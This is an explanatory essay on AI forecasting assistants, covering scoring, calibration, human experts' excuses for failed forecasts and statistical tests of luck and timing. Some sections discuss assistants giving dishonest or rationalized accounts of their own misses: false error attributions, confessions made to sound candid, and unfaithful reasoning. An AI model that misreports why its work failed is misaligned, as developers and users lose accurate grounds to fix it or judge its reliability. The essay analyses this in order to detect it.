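# Training AI Forecasting Assistants to Explain Their Own Errors Honestly

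## What is an honest account of a missed forecast?

An AI forecasting assistant is a program that uses a large language model to estimate how likely future events are. A user might ask it whether a government will fall before the autumn or whether a car maker will hit its delivery target. The assistant looks for relevant information, reasons about it and states a probability. Some of its forecasts miss, meaning that they gave the actual outcome a low probability. The user or the developer can then ask for a post-mortem, an account of why the forecast missed. The assistant will nearly always produce a fluent one, because language models produce fluent text. Whether to believe it is a separate question from how well the assistant forecasts.

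### From a question to a probability

Most assistants work in two stages. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes them in the system used by Mantic, a forecasting start-up. First, research agents, which are models that can run searches, gather the context. For the question "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?" they would look up the military build-up in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and the health of the Venezuelan economy. A second model then reads a summary of this research, reasons in writing and lays out several scenarios in which the event could happen, each with a weight and a spread of possible dates. The system combines the weighted scenarios to get the probability.

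Metaculus, a platform that hosts forecasting questions and tournaments, uses a simpler design for its own bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reprints the prompt, which is about thirty lines long. The model writes down what happens if nothing changes, then one scenario for No and one for Yes, and then gives a probability. The bot typically does this five times and submits a combined forecast.

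A post-mortem will often draw on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, but Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that coherent reasoning need not be faithful. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually led to the answer.

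Developers can improve an assistant by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a formula gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Mantic did this with about 10,000 questions whose outcomes the company knew and the model did not. In this outcome-only training, the reward depended on the stated probability and the outcome, not on the reasons the model wrote. Thinking Machines reports that the model's score on a set of Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it marginally ahead of the leading general models in the comparison. The training improved the model's forecasts, but it did not directly reward truthful explanations of the bad ones.

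### Resolution, the Brier score and calibration

A forecasting question needs rules, fixed in advance by its writers, for deciding its official answer. Resolution is the moment when the question gets that answer. The rules sometimes fail. For example, Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament. Xu and colleagues add that a forecast may draw only on information available before it is made, a condition that matters a good deal for post-mortems because the same limit applies to blame. A forecaster can be at fault for neglecting evidence that someone could have found at the time, but not for missing information that appeared later.

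In an invented example, an assistant gives an 80% chance on 1 June that the central bank will cut its rate by 30 June. The bank doesn't cut its rate until 24 July, so the question resolves No.

The usual measure of such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Here the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If the bank had cut in time, the score would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall Brier score is the average over many questions.

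Squaring the difference has a useful consequence. Suppose that an event really has probability q and the forecaster states p. The score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

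A single bad score does not show that the forecaster erred. If the true chance of a June cut was 80%, then 80% was the best possible forecast, and the formula would still give it a score of 0.64 one time in five.

A longer record can show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, which found that the crowd's forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved Yes, so a program that answered 33% to every one would have been almost perfectly calibrated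 but useless.

### How good the assistants are in 2026

Metaculus has compared bots with its professional forecasters since 2024. To calculate the head-to-head score, it divides the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03 per question, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Their score was −1.25 by spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer season, or about a quarter of one percent less probability.

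A gap that small is indistinguishable from noise (p = 0.935), so the summer season was a statistical tie, though that does not prove the two sides were equal. Each side was a team of ten whose forecasts Metaculus combined. When forecasters were ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion or a stronger one. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, for the first time. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) notes that two AI systems finished ahead of all the 600-odd human entrants. A season of the Cup has only about fifty questions, and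 Alexander cautions in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that luck plays a large part in any such contest.

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate. The superforecasting firm Good Judgment disputes the conclusion. Its *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not equalled its people in its client work, though the sample is small. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question, but the old human baseline is a real weakness. Metaculus's comparison avoids it because the professionals and the bots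 answer the same questions in the same season.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that nobody yet knows how far this success carries over to other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions (if this happens, how likely is that?), and truly causal questions are even harder to test. An error attribution, the part of a post-mortem that assigns the miss to one or more causes, is a causal claim. It implies that the forecast would have been different if a particular input had been different. Matching professionals on questions about elections and car deliveries is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can get such claims right.

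### Being right, being calibrated, admitting a miss, naming its cause

Back to the central bank. Asked what went wrong, the assistant has three respectable answers to hand. It could blame an inflation figure that it read before forecasting and that the statistics office later revised. It could point to a sudden rise in the oil price in mid-June. Or it could plead timing, since the cut came only 24 days after the deadline. In the example all three are facts. (Human experts reach for the same kinds of excuse, sometimes with good reason.)

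The assistant may have stated 80% for none of these reasons. Perhaps it mostly copied the odds implied by financial markets. Good Judgment argues that this happens on real interest-rate questions. It says that an AI anchored to market trackers will move when the market moves, whereas its superforecasters barely responded to salient news while the US Federal Reserve had given no signal, and were right. If the assistant in the example copied the market, blaming the inflation figure is a false attribution, because that figure did not move the forecast, and leaving out the market odds is an omission. The oil price rose after 1 June, so it cannot have moved the forecast. Citing it amounts to a claim about the world, namely that a June cut was on course until the rise in oil prices prevented it.

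People conflate several virtues when they call a forecaster honest about mistakes. The assistant got this forecast wrong, putting most of its probability on the wrong side. It may still well be calibrated, because calibration is a property of its whole record. A forecaster can also be right on one question and poorly calibrated overall. Thinking Machines describes a simulation in which an overconfident forecast outscored a calibrated one in 60% of 250 simulated worlds. The calibrated forecast was still clearly ahead on average, because the overconfident one scored so badly when it was wrong.

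An admission is a model's statement that its attempt failed, whether or not it includes a reason. For example, "I gave 80% to a cut by 30 June, and there was none" is a complete admission, but it doesn't explain the miss. The model also loses little by admitting the miss, because the probability and the resolution are both on record and a denial would fool nobody.

No such record contains the true cause of a miss. To identify it, someone has to know what the assistant would have forecast without the inflation figure, or without the market odds. One way to find out is a counterfactual rerun, which means running the forecaster again with one input changed. Until someone does that, an assistant can admit every miss but give the wrong cause each time, and its users will probably still think it is candid.

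### Honest and accurate are different things

A model's account of a missed forecast is honest if it states what the model has grounds to believe influenced the forecast, with no more confidence than those grounds support. It is accurate if it identifies what actually influenced the forecast, so an account can be honest but inaccurate, or accurate but dishonest.

Suppose the assistant's search log shows the inflation figure and its written reasoning discusses the figure at length. The assistant names the figure as the likely cause but adds that it cannot be sure. If the developer then reruns the forecast without the figure and gets 80% again, the account was wrong but still honest. Now suppose a different assistant, with no log or other evidence, states that it relied too heavily on market odds, because such a confession sounds candid. Even if a rerun happens to confirm this, the account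 was not honest, because the assistant stated it as fact without grounds. A developer who rewards only accuracy will therefore sometimes reward lucky guesses. Rewarding accounts for sounding candid will produce more confessions, whether or not they are true.

Dishonest and mistaken accounts also differ in whether the speaker had better information than it gave. Whether a language model believes anything in the human sense is disputed, but a practical test is to ask again, in another form or in a setting where a flattering answer gains nothing. If the model then names the market odds as what moved its forecast, it had the information all along, and calling the first account a lie seems fair. In a sincere rationalization, the model has no access to what moved its forecast, so it gives an explanation that usually fits such a miss, and it will keep giving that explanation however anyone asks.

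Lying and rationalization need different training. Rewarding candour might stop a model from lying, since it already has the true explanation and only needs an incentive to give it. The same reward can do little about rationalization, because the model lacks the true explanation. It needs evidence about its own forecast, or else training to say that it does not know.

### Who relies on a post-mortem

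Developers have the most obvious use for an honest account. Suppose a bug in the search tool hides recent news from the assistant and causes a missed forecast. If the assistant blames an unforeseeable event, nobody looks for the bug, and it keeps making forecasts worse. Human explanations aren't fully reliable either. When Metaculus asked bot makers what others should learn from their experience, they warned, among other things, that resolution criteria and edge cases cause catastrophic misses. Wilson expects some of the lessons to be misperceptions, because bot makers often can't run controlled tests.

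The Brier score can be used to estimate roughly how much a wrong diagnosis matters. Suppose the assistant forecast 80% because of the market odds when the evidence supported 60%. That error adds an average penalty of (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 per forecast, on top of the 0.24 expected from chance alone. If the assistant blames the inflation figure in its post-mortem, the developer buys a better data feed, but the extra 0.04 remains on every similar question.

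A dishonest account misleads users about how much to trust the assistant. A company treasurer who delayed a loan because of the 80% forecast will want to know whether to rely on the next one. If the assistant blames bad data when it actually repeated the market's odds, the treasurer may trust it again once the data improve, without learning that those odds were available for free.

The assistant may also read its own post-mortems. Xu and colleagues' account of forecasting agents includes methods in which a model criticizes its own work, and others that carry written lessons from one attempt to the next. In such a system, a false post-mortem becomes an input to later forecasts.

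People could check these accounts by hand, and somebody might for a single interest-rate decision. But according to Thinking Machines, Mantic's newer agent has made 100,000 forecasts of revenue and earnings for S&P 500 companies under fifty scenarios. No team of analysts will investigate the misses in a batch that size individually.

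## Which excuses do human forecasters use, and when are they true?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent much of his career collecting excuses like those in the central bank example from experts on world politics. In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) traced his interest to the 1980s, when liberal advisers were sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservative advisers were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Both camps explained away what happened next. He heard the same thing about the Iraq War. Experts said "It almost went my way" or "I'll be proved right later" rather than concede that their theory was wrong. Language models learned to write from human text, so these are natural excuses to look for in a model's post-mortem.

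### Four defences

In the second of two studies in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock asked 38 specialists on the Soviet Union whether the Communist Party would keep power, 26 on South Africa whether white minority rule would last, and 29 on Canada whether Quebec would secede. He interviewed them again after the outcome. By then the Party had fallen, South Africa had held an election open to all races, and Quebec's voters had rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point. Because the forecasts were on record, Tetlock could compare the reactions of experts who had been wrong with those of experts who had been right.

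He found four defences:

- Background conditions changed. Every forecast assumes that the rest of the world stays roughly as it is. Someone who expected white rule to last in South Africa could say that the forecast had assumed a continuing Cold War.
- It almost happened. For those who had expected the Communist Party to hold on, the near miss was the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded with more resolute plotters.
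- It will happen yet. Quebec is still in Canada, but on this view it is only a matter of time before it leaves.
- Politics cannot be predicted. The forecast failed because all such forecasts are largely guesswork, so the failure says nothing about the forecaster's theory.

Experts whose forecasts had failed used these defences more than experts whose forecasts had come true. The experts who used them most scored high on a measure of the need for closure, a preference for simple explanations and firm conclusions. They also kept most of their confidence in the theory behind the failed forecast.

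The study has a small sample of ninety-three specialists and three countries. Everyone who was wrong about the Soviet Union was wrong about the same event, probably for related reasons. The study also doesn't show that the excuses were false. The coup did take place, and Quebec's referendum was close.

Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, drew on a much larger project of 284 experts and about 28,000 forecasts, and it added to the list of defences. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, counts seven. The additions include bad luck, a flawed test, and "the right mistake", which means erring on the safe side. For example, an analyst who overestimates a military threat may say that underestimating it would have been worse. That may justify buying more tanks, but it is a poor reason for the analyst to state a higher probability than they believe.

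These excuses are easier to make when the forecast was vague. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. An expert who forecasts that vaguely may not need an excuse. An AI assistant that states a number and a deadline can't rely on vagueness, though it can still use the other defences.

### How far experts changed their minds

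For the book, Tetlock placed his experts on a scale between hedgehogs, who apply one big theory everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily. The names come from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. He then compared how far each type shifted their beliefs after a surprise with how far they should have under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

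The calculation needs three numbers: how confident the expert is in her theory, how likely the theory makes the event, and how likely a rival theory makes it. In an invented case, an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gives a government a 90% chance of surviving the year. The rival theory gives it 40%. The government falls, an outcome to which her theory gave 10% and the rival 60%. Her confidence should now be

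(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4.

Under Bayes' rule, she should therefore drop from 80% to 40%. Another review of the book, Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs 19%. Here, a typical fox would drop to about 56% and a typical hedgehog to about 72%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

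People who move too little after a failed forecast aren't necessarily making excuses, because they may be slow to change any opinion. Comparing how they respond to forecasts that came true helps distinguish the two. In those cases, according to LeCompte, foxes moved 60% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs 80%. So foxes were slow but even-handed, while hedgehogs moved about four times as much of the prescribed distance when their forecasts came true as when they failed.

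The invented case also shows how an excuse can contradict the original forecast. Suppose the expert says that the government very nearly survived and that its fall came down to luck. She is in effect saying that, even on her own theory, a fall was more likely than the 10% she gave it. If her theory had given it a 40% chance, the same formula would leave her at 73%, almost exactly where the hedgehog stopped. But then she should have forecast a 60% chance of survival, and she said 90%. She can claim both the bold forecast and the mild penalty only by changing the forecast after seeing the result.

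Some experts misremembered their own forecasts. Collins reports that many claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. According to LeCompte, they also remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were, and hedgehogs showed more of this hindsight bias than foxes. Experts who wrongly remember being right see no error to explain. This mistake is easy to catch in an AI assistant if someone has kept a log of its forecasts.

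### When an excuse is fair

These defences are sometimes true. Shocks do happen, some outcomes do depend on a handful of votes, and predicted events sometimes happen a year late. The philosophy of science also offers a respectable argument for protecting a theory from its first failures. Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of secondary assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers adjust the belt first. If they dropped the core every time, no theory would survive long enough for anyone to develop it. Bayes' rule supports this up to a point, since the expert in the invented case should still be 40% confident in her theory after a bad miss.

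A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions can absorb any result. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues find this fault in their own field, where sceptics think long-range political forecasting is futile and "meliorists" think it sometimes works. Each side has enough ready answers to explain away almost any data. They propose that the two sides design a study together and bet on its result in advance. Reviewers would then score how hard each side works to deflect unwelcome findings and whether its defences lead to new, testable hypotheses.

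In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists on borders and secession forecast no better than non-specialists. A meliorist might blame the rushed conditions, since participants spent about a minute on each country, but specialists on nuclear weapons worked just as fast and did beat the non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues find a second excuse more plausible, that political scientists understand secession less well than engineers understand bombs. This excuse can be tested, because it implies that expertise should help more in fields with firmer science.

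Few forecasters will run a joint study after every miss. An easier check is whether they apply the same excuse to their hits and to other people's misses. Someone who excuses an expert for predicting secession because the referendum was narrowly defeated shouldn't give much credit to the expert who predicted the opposite. Someone who blames a miss on politics being unpredictable should accept that this was also true when their forecasts succeeded.

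Tetlock's experts did badly on this check. Collins notes that they commonly called their own failed predictions near misses, but almost none of them made the same allowance for others. In the first study in the 1998 paper, experts tended to reject the same argument, that history had nearly gone differently, when it counted against their preferred theory. In both studies, these tendencies were strongest among people with a high need for closure.

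Tetlock also adjusted the forecasters' scores to allow for their excuses. When he gave partial credit for near misses, the hedgehogs gained on the foxes because they had more misses to excuse, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap. Adjusting for "the right mistake" didn't close it either. Some hedgehogs objected that the questions covered too short a period and that they would be proved right in the long run. Collins points out that the hedgehogs' ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could be right about the long run.

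The check identifies people who use an excuse selectively, and it needs a record of several forecasts to do so. It can't establish whether an excuse is true in a given case. A biased expert, for example, may be right that a particular vote was a fluke. Someone who attributes every result to luck, good or bad, passes easily while saying nothing useful, although to be consistent, that person would also have to stop making confident forecasts. Judging a single excuse requires looking at the facts, and two of the most common excuses have good test cases.

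### "Nobody could have seen it coming": inflation in 2021

US consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93% over the months of 2021. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) compares this with the forecasts made during that year. The Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89%, the Congressional Budget Office 2.65%, and the policy committee of the Federal Reserve 3.83% (for a slightly different price index). These were single figures, so they don't show how likely the forecasters thought a surge was. Still, all three forecasts were too low, which makes it sound reasonable to call the surge unforeseeable.

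Whether the 2021 inflation surge was foreseeable depends on the evidence available at the time. Stevanović writes that by December 2020, an index of pressure on global supply chains was four standard deviations above its historical average. Oil prices were recovering about as fast as they had risen early in the 1973 embargo, and both the central bank and the government were stimulating the economy heavily. The only close American precedent since the Second World War was the 1970s. He concludes that forecasters had the information but failed to recognize what it meant.

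To show that they could have used it, he takes a simple statistical model that predicts inflation from its recent values. Fitted to monthly data from 1960 to 2020, it gives a flat forecast of around 3.5% for 2021, because the calm decades before the pandemic dominate the sample. He then works out how far the same kind of model would have undershot inflation in the year from February 1978 and adds those errors to the 2021 forecast. The corrected forecast averages 6.83%, which almost exactly matches actual inflation.

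A match that close should make a reader suspicious, because Stevanović published the exercise in 2026, after the outcome was known, and a researcher who can choose any past year can usually find one that fits. He partly answers this objection. Fitting the model to the whole period from 1973 to 1980 also brings its forecast much nearer to what happened, as does weighting past months by how closely their oil price movements resembled those of December 2020. He also says that in May 2021 he made a forecast based on the 1970s that was far above any other available at the time, though inflation had already been climbing for several months by then. The exercise shows that a forecaster could have given serious weight to a surge in December 2020, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone should have forecast 6.83%.

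A survey of ordinary households provides a check free of hindsight, because it recorded their answers at the time. In February 2021, before any large surprise in the price data, the median American over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% over the coming year, and the median person under 40 expected 3.0%. By the middle of the year, the older group expected nearly 6%, while the younger group still expected less than 5%. Stevanović attributes the difference to the older group's memories of the 1970s. But older people had already been expecting about half a point more than the young before 2020, so some of their success in 2021 came from a habit of expecting higher inflation. That habit doesn't explain why the gap widened to nearly two points just as the surge began.

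So the strong form of the excuse is false, since the warning signs were public and some people responded to them. A weaker form is more defensible. Standard methods could hardly have caught the change in December 2020, because even models built to detect a new regime need some data from it first. Nobody could have known the full size of the surge either, because demand later in 2021 added about 2.5 percentage points to the peak, by Stevanović's estimate. The excuse is less convincing for forecasts made later in the year. In November 2021, after months of rapid price rises, the median professional forecast for the year was still only 4.62%.

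If an unusual supply shock explains the forecasters' miss in 2021, then the absence of such shocks explains part of their good record in the decades before. A forecaster who accepts the first point but not the second is using the excuse selectively.

### "Right eventually": the forecasts of 1988 and 1997

The timing excuse is hard to test because it has no deadline. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century, and almost anything possible will happen eventually. A fair test requires old forecasts with long horizons, and Tetlock's early work includes a few. He asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. The last 25-year period ended in 2022,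 when Tetlock and colleagues could score all the forecasts.

The 1988 list had 21 candidates, all of which looked like plausible risks at the time.

| Candidate in 1988 | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (tests in 1998) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan (tests in 1998) | No | Yes | Yes |
| North Korea (first test in 2006) | No | No | Yes |
| The other 18 | No | No | No |

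A forecaster who had expected Pakistan to declare itself a nuclear power by 1993 could have said "not yet" and been proved right five years later. The same excuse about North Korea would have taken 13 years to come true. But a forecaster who had used it for all 21 candidates in 1993 would have been right about three of them within 25 years. Borders changed somewhat more often, with nine of the 40 possible changes that the 1997 group considered taking place within 25 years. Quebec's secession, the standard example of a change said to be only a matter of time, was not one of the nine.

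The three horizons also let forecasters who expect an event to come slowly say so beforehand, so they don't need the excuse later. They can give it 10% within five years and 70% within 25, and will score well if it takes 20. The forecasters did use the longer horizons this way, though modestly, raising their probabilities on average by four percentage points between the 5-year and 10-year questions and by eight more for 25 years. An expert who gave an event 90% within five years and later says that only his timing was wrong could have made the slower forecast, but didn't.

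Tetlock and colleagues also tested the excuse "it almost happened" by rescoring forecasts as if events had turned out differently. They judged one alternative history, in which Iran became a nuclear power, to be at least moderately plausible. Under that history, the experts' lead over the non-experts rose only from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When they rescored the forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded, everyone's scores got slightly worse, and specialists on secession still did no better than anyone else. Near misses like these therefore do little to explain who forecast well.

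One much more drastic change, an imagined nuclear war between 1997 and 2007, did reverse the ranking. The nuclear experts had thought such a war less likely than the non-experts had. Because none happened, the experts' average Brier score on that question was 0.01, against 0.06 for the non-experts. If one had happened, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war in those years. But an expert who wants credit for things that almost happened has to accept that some of the best scores in the study may also have depended on luck.

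This study's evidence is weak in places. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 specialized in nuclear weapons. The answer scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, which led people to round small risks down, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers chose the near misses themselves, in informal discussions with colleagues. But the timing excuse depends on the dates in the table, which none of these problems affect.

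In 1997, one forecaster made a claim about timing that others could check. The forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves, and that "North Korea is 5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons within a year or so, and North Korea did so after nine years.

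## How much of a poor record can be put down to chance or timing?

Even perfectly calibrated 80% forecasts miss one time in five, so the missed June interest-rate forecast is only weak evidence about the assistant. If the right figure was 60%, the chance of a miss was 40% instead of 20%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should now give 60% a two-in-three chance of being right. That is far from proof that the assistant was overconfident, and the event can't be repeated to collect more evidence.

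### A hundred forecasts at 80%

A long record settles more. Imagine that the assistant has given 80% to 100 events that have nothing to do with one another. If it is calibrated, about 20 of them should fail to happen. The number will vary from one batch of 100 to the next, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of

√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4.

So 17 or 24 misses would be unremarkable. But 35 would be 15 more than expected, or 3.75 standard deviations, and a calibrated forecaster would do that badly in only about one batch in 3,000. A single miss favored a true hit rate of 60% over one of 80% by two to one, and this batch would favor it by about 260 to one.

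Any one of the 35 misses may still have been bad luck. But if an assistant blames bad luck in all 35 post-mortems, its explanation is very hard to reconcile with its record, however reasonable each post-mortem sounds alone. If events that the assistant puts at 80% really have about a 65% chance, all 100 forecasts were too high, including the 65 that came true. It would therefore be a mistake to look for 15 faulty forecasts to explain the misses beyond the expected 20. Developers who ask for post-mortems only after misses will never examine the forecasts that were too high but came true.

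### One common shock

The calculation depends on the questions being unrelated. If many of them concerned inflation, interest rates and consumer spending in the same summer, one jump in the oil price could have sunk dozens of forecasts together. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, work out how much this matters for elections, where the same polling error can spoil the forecasts for many states at once. Take T separate periods with N forecasts in each. Let ρ be the correlation between any two hits or misses in the same period, and σ² the variance of a single one (here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). The variance of the share of correct forecasts is then

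σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

With all 100 forecasts in one period and a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the miss rate is 0.01744, so the standard deviation is 13.2 misses instead of 4. The 15 extra misses are then only 1.14 standard deviations above the average, which is not unusual.

Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between them, 100 forecasts carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Covering more periods would help a good deal, but adding questions about the same summer would hardly help, because the variance due to the correlation doesn't shrink as the number of forecasts grows.

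| How the 100 forecasts are related | Standard deviation (misses) | 15 extra misses, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.0 | 3.75 |
| One period, correlation 0.1 | 13.2 | 1.14 |
| Ten separate periods of ten, correlation 0.1 within each | 5.5 | 2.7 |

An assistant with 35 misses can therefore reasonably blame one common shock, but others can test that explanation. Suppose the shock was to the oil price, and 40 of the 100 questions depended on it. If the shock caused the extra misses, the other 60 questions should have about the usual 12 misses, leaving 23 among the 40. If the misses are instead spread evenly, with 14 among the 40 and 21 among the 60, then the questions unrelated to oil have nearly three standard deviations more misses than expected. Whoever runs the test has to sort the questions before looking at the misses, because almost any question can be connected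 to oil afterwards.

Correlation makes misses cluster, but it doesn't raise their long-run average. When the assistant said 80%, the other 20% covered everything that could go wrong, including oil shocks. An assistant that misses 35 of 100 such forecasts in a turbulent summer should therefore miss fewer than 20 of 100 in quiet ones. If it still misses 20 in quiet summers, it is overconfident.

A shock that affects many forecasts at once can also make a record look better than it should. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a system forecasting American politics in 2025 from a date before the 2024 presidential election. If it assumed one winner and made every other forecast fit that guess, it would have about an even chance of an excellent score. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast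 date for each, so that no single election affects more than one period.

### Splitting the Brier score

Counting misses works for forecasts that all state the same probability. For a mixed record, forecasters can use a method from meteorology, which Allan Murphy set out in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). It splits the average Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

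For example, if we add another 100 forecasts at 20% to the 100 at 80%, and 35 of the added events happen, then half of all 200 events have happened. Uncertainty depends only on this overall frequency, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Both groups are off by 15 percentage points, so it is 0.15² = 0.0225. Despite the name, lower reliability is better. Murphy's "resolution" measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, not when a question is resolved. It is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. This gap is (0.65 − 0.5)² for one group and (0.35 − 0.5)² for the other, so resolution is also 0.0225.

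The total is 0.25, exactly what the assistant would have scored by answering 50% every time. It could tell likely events from unlikely ones, but it exaggerated the difference enough to cancel the benefit. This is easy to correct. Replacing each 80% with 65% and each 20% with 35% would lower the score on this record to 0.2275. The weather-forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can fix poor reliability but can't improve resolution, so the assistant would need better evidence or better judgment to score much lower than that.

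The repair may work less well on new questions. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, a decomposition calculated from a finite record overstates what recalibration could achieve, because some of the apparent miscalibration is chance. By the earlier arithmetic, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average reliability term of 0.0016 on 100 forecasts at 80% if the outcomes were independent, but 0.0174 if they had a pairwise correlation of 0.1. In a summer with a common shock, most of the assistant's reliability term of 0.0225 could be chance.

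Paleka and colleagues give an extreme case, in which 100 cardinals enter a conclave and a forecaster must say how likely each is to become pope. Giving everyone 1% produces perfect calibration. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. She looks badly calibrated because one of the five became pope, which is 20% rather than the 10% she forecast. But her Brier score is better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

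The decomposition is useless for a single forecast. Applied to the missed June forecast alone, it gives a reliability term of 0.64 and zero for the other two terms, so it attributes the whole penalty to miscalibration even if 80% was the best possible forecast.

### Bias, missing information and noise

Reliability also doesn't show the direction of an error. If only 5 of the 100 events given 20% had happened, rather than 35, the gap would still be 15 points and the reliability term still 0.0225. But the assistant's forecasts would be too high at both ends of the scale, rather than too extreme at both ends.

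A newer model separates these cases. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. If she knows nothing else, she should say 25%. If she learns how the first flip landed, she should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Her forecasts now vary with the outcome, and this useful variation is information. If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she starts from 36% and her forecasts are too high on average, which is bias. If she mistakes a toss of an unrelated coin for the first flip, her forecasts move between 0% and 50% in a way unrelated to the outcome, which is noise.

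For real events, the model assumes that an event happens when the sum of all the relevant signals, past and future, is above zero. Bias is the average difference between the forecaster's reading of the signals and the true sum. Information is the covariance between her reading and the true sum, or how far they move together, and noise is the remaining variance in her reading. Overconfidence counts as noise because random error pushes forecasts too close to 0% or 100%, so the assistant whose forecasts are too extreme has a noise problem. The one whose forecasts are too high at both ends is biased.

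Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. Removing all noise would have cut the forecasters' Brier scores by about half. Removing bias would have cut them by about a quarter, as would supplying the missing information. The researchers had designed a course in probability to correct people's biases, and had favoured that explanation for its benefits. The results showed that, among people working alone, the course improved scores by 6.2% through less noise and only 0.8% through less bias.

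These are averages over many questions. Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias in forecasts of a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". The model also leaves out how a forecaster reached her judgment. It could show that the assistant's forecasts are generally noisy, but not that noise caused the June miss, let alone that the inflation figure or the market odds did.

Developers have one advantage over people who study human forecasters, because they can ask an assistant the same question several times. If it answers 55%, 80% and 65% on three runs with the same evidence, developers can see some of the noise before the question resolves. Consistent answers don't rule out noise, though. An assistant that always overreacts to the same irrelevant news story will give a steady answer, but the model would still count its reaction as noise.

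### "Right eventually" is a claim about dates

The assistant's last excuse for its June forecast was timing, a defence Tetlock also heard from human experts. The bank did cut its rate, but on 24 July. Whether the excuse is valid depends on how likely the assistant thought a July cut was, and "80% by 30 June" doesn't show that.

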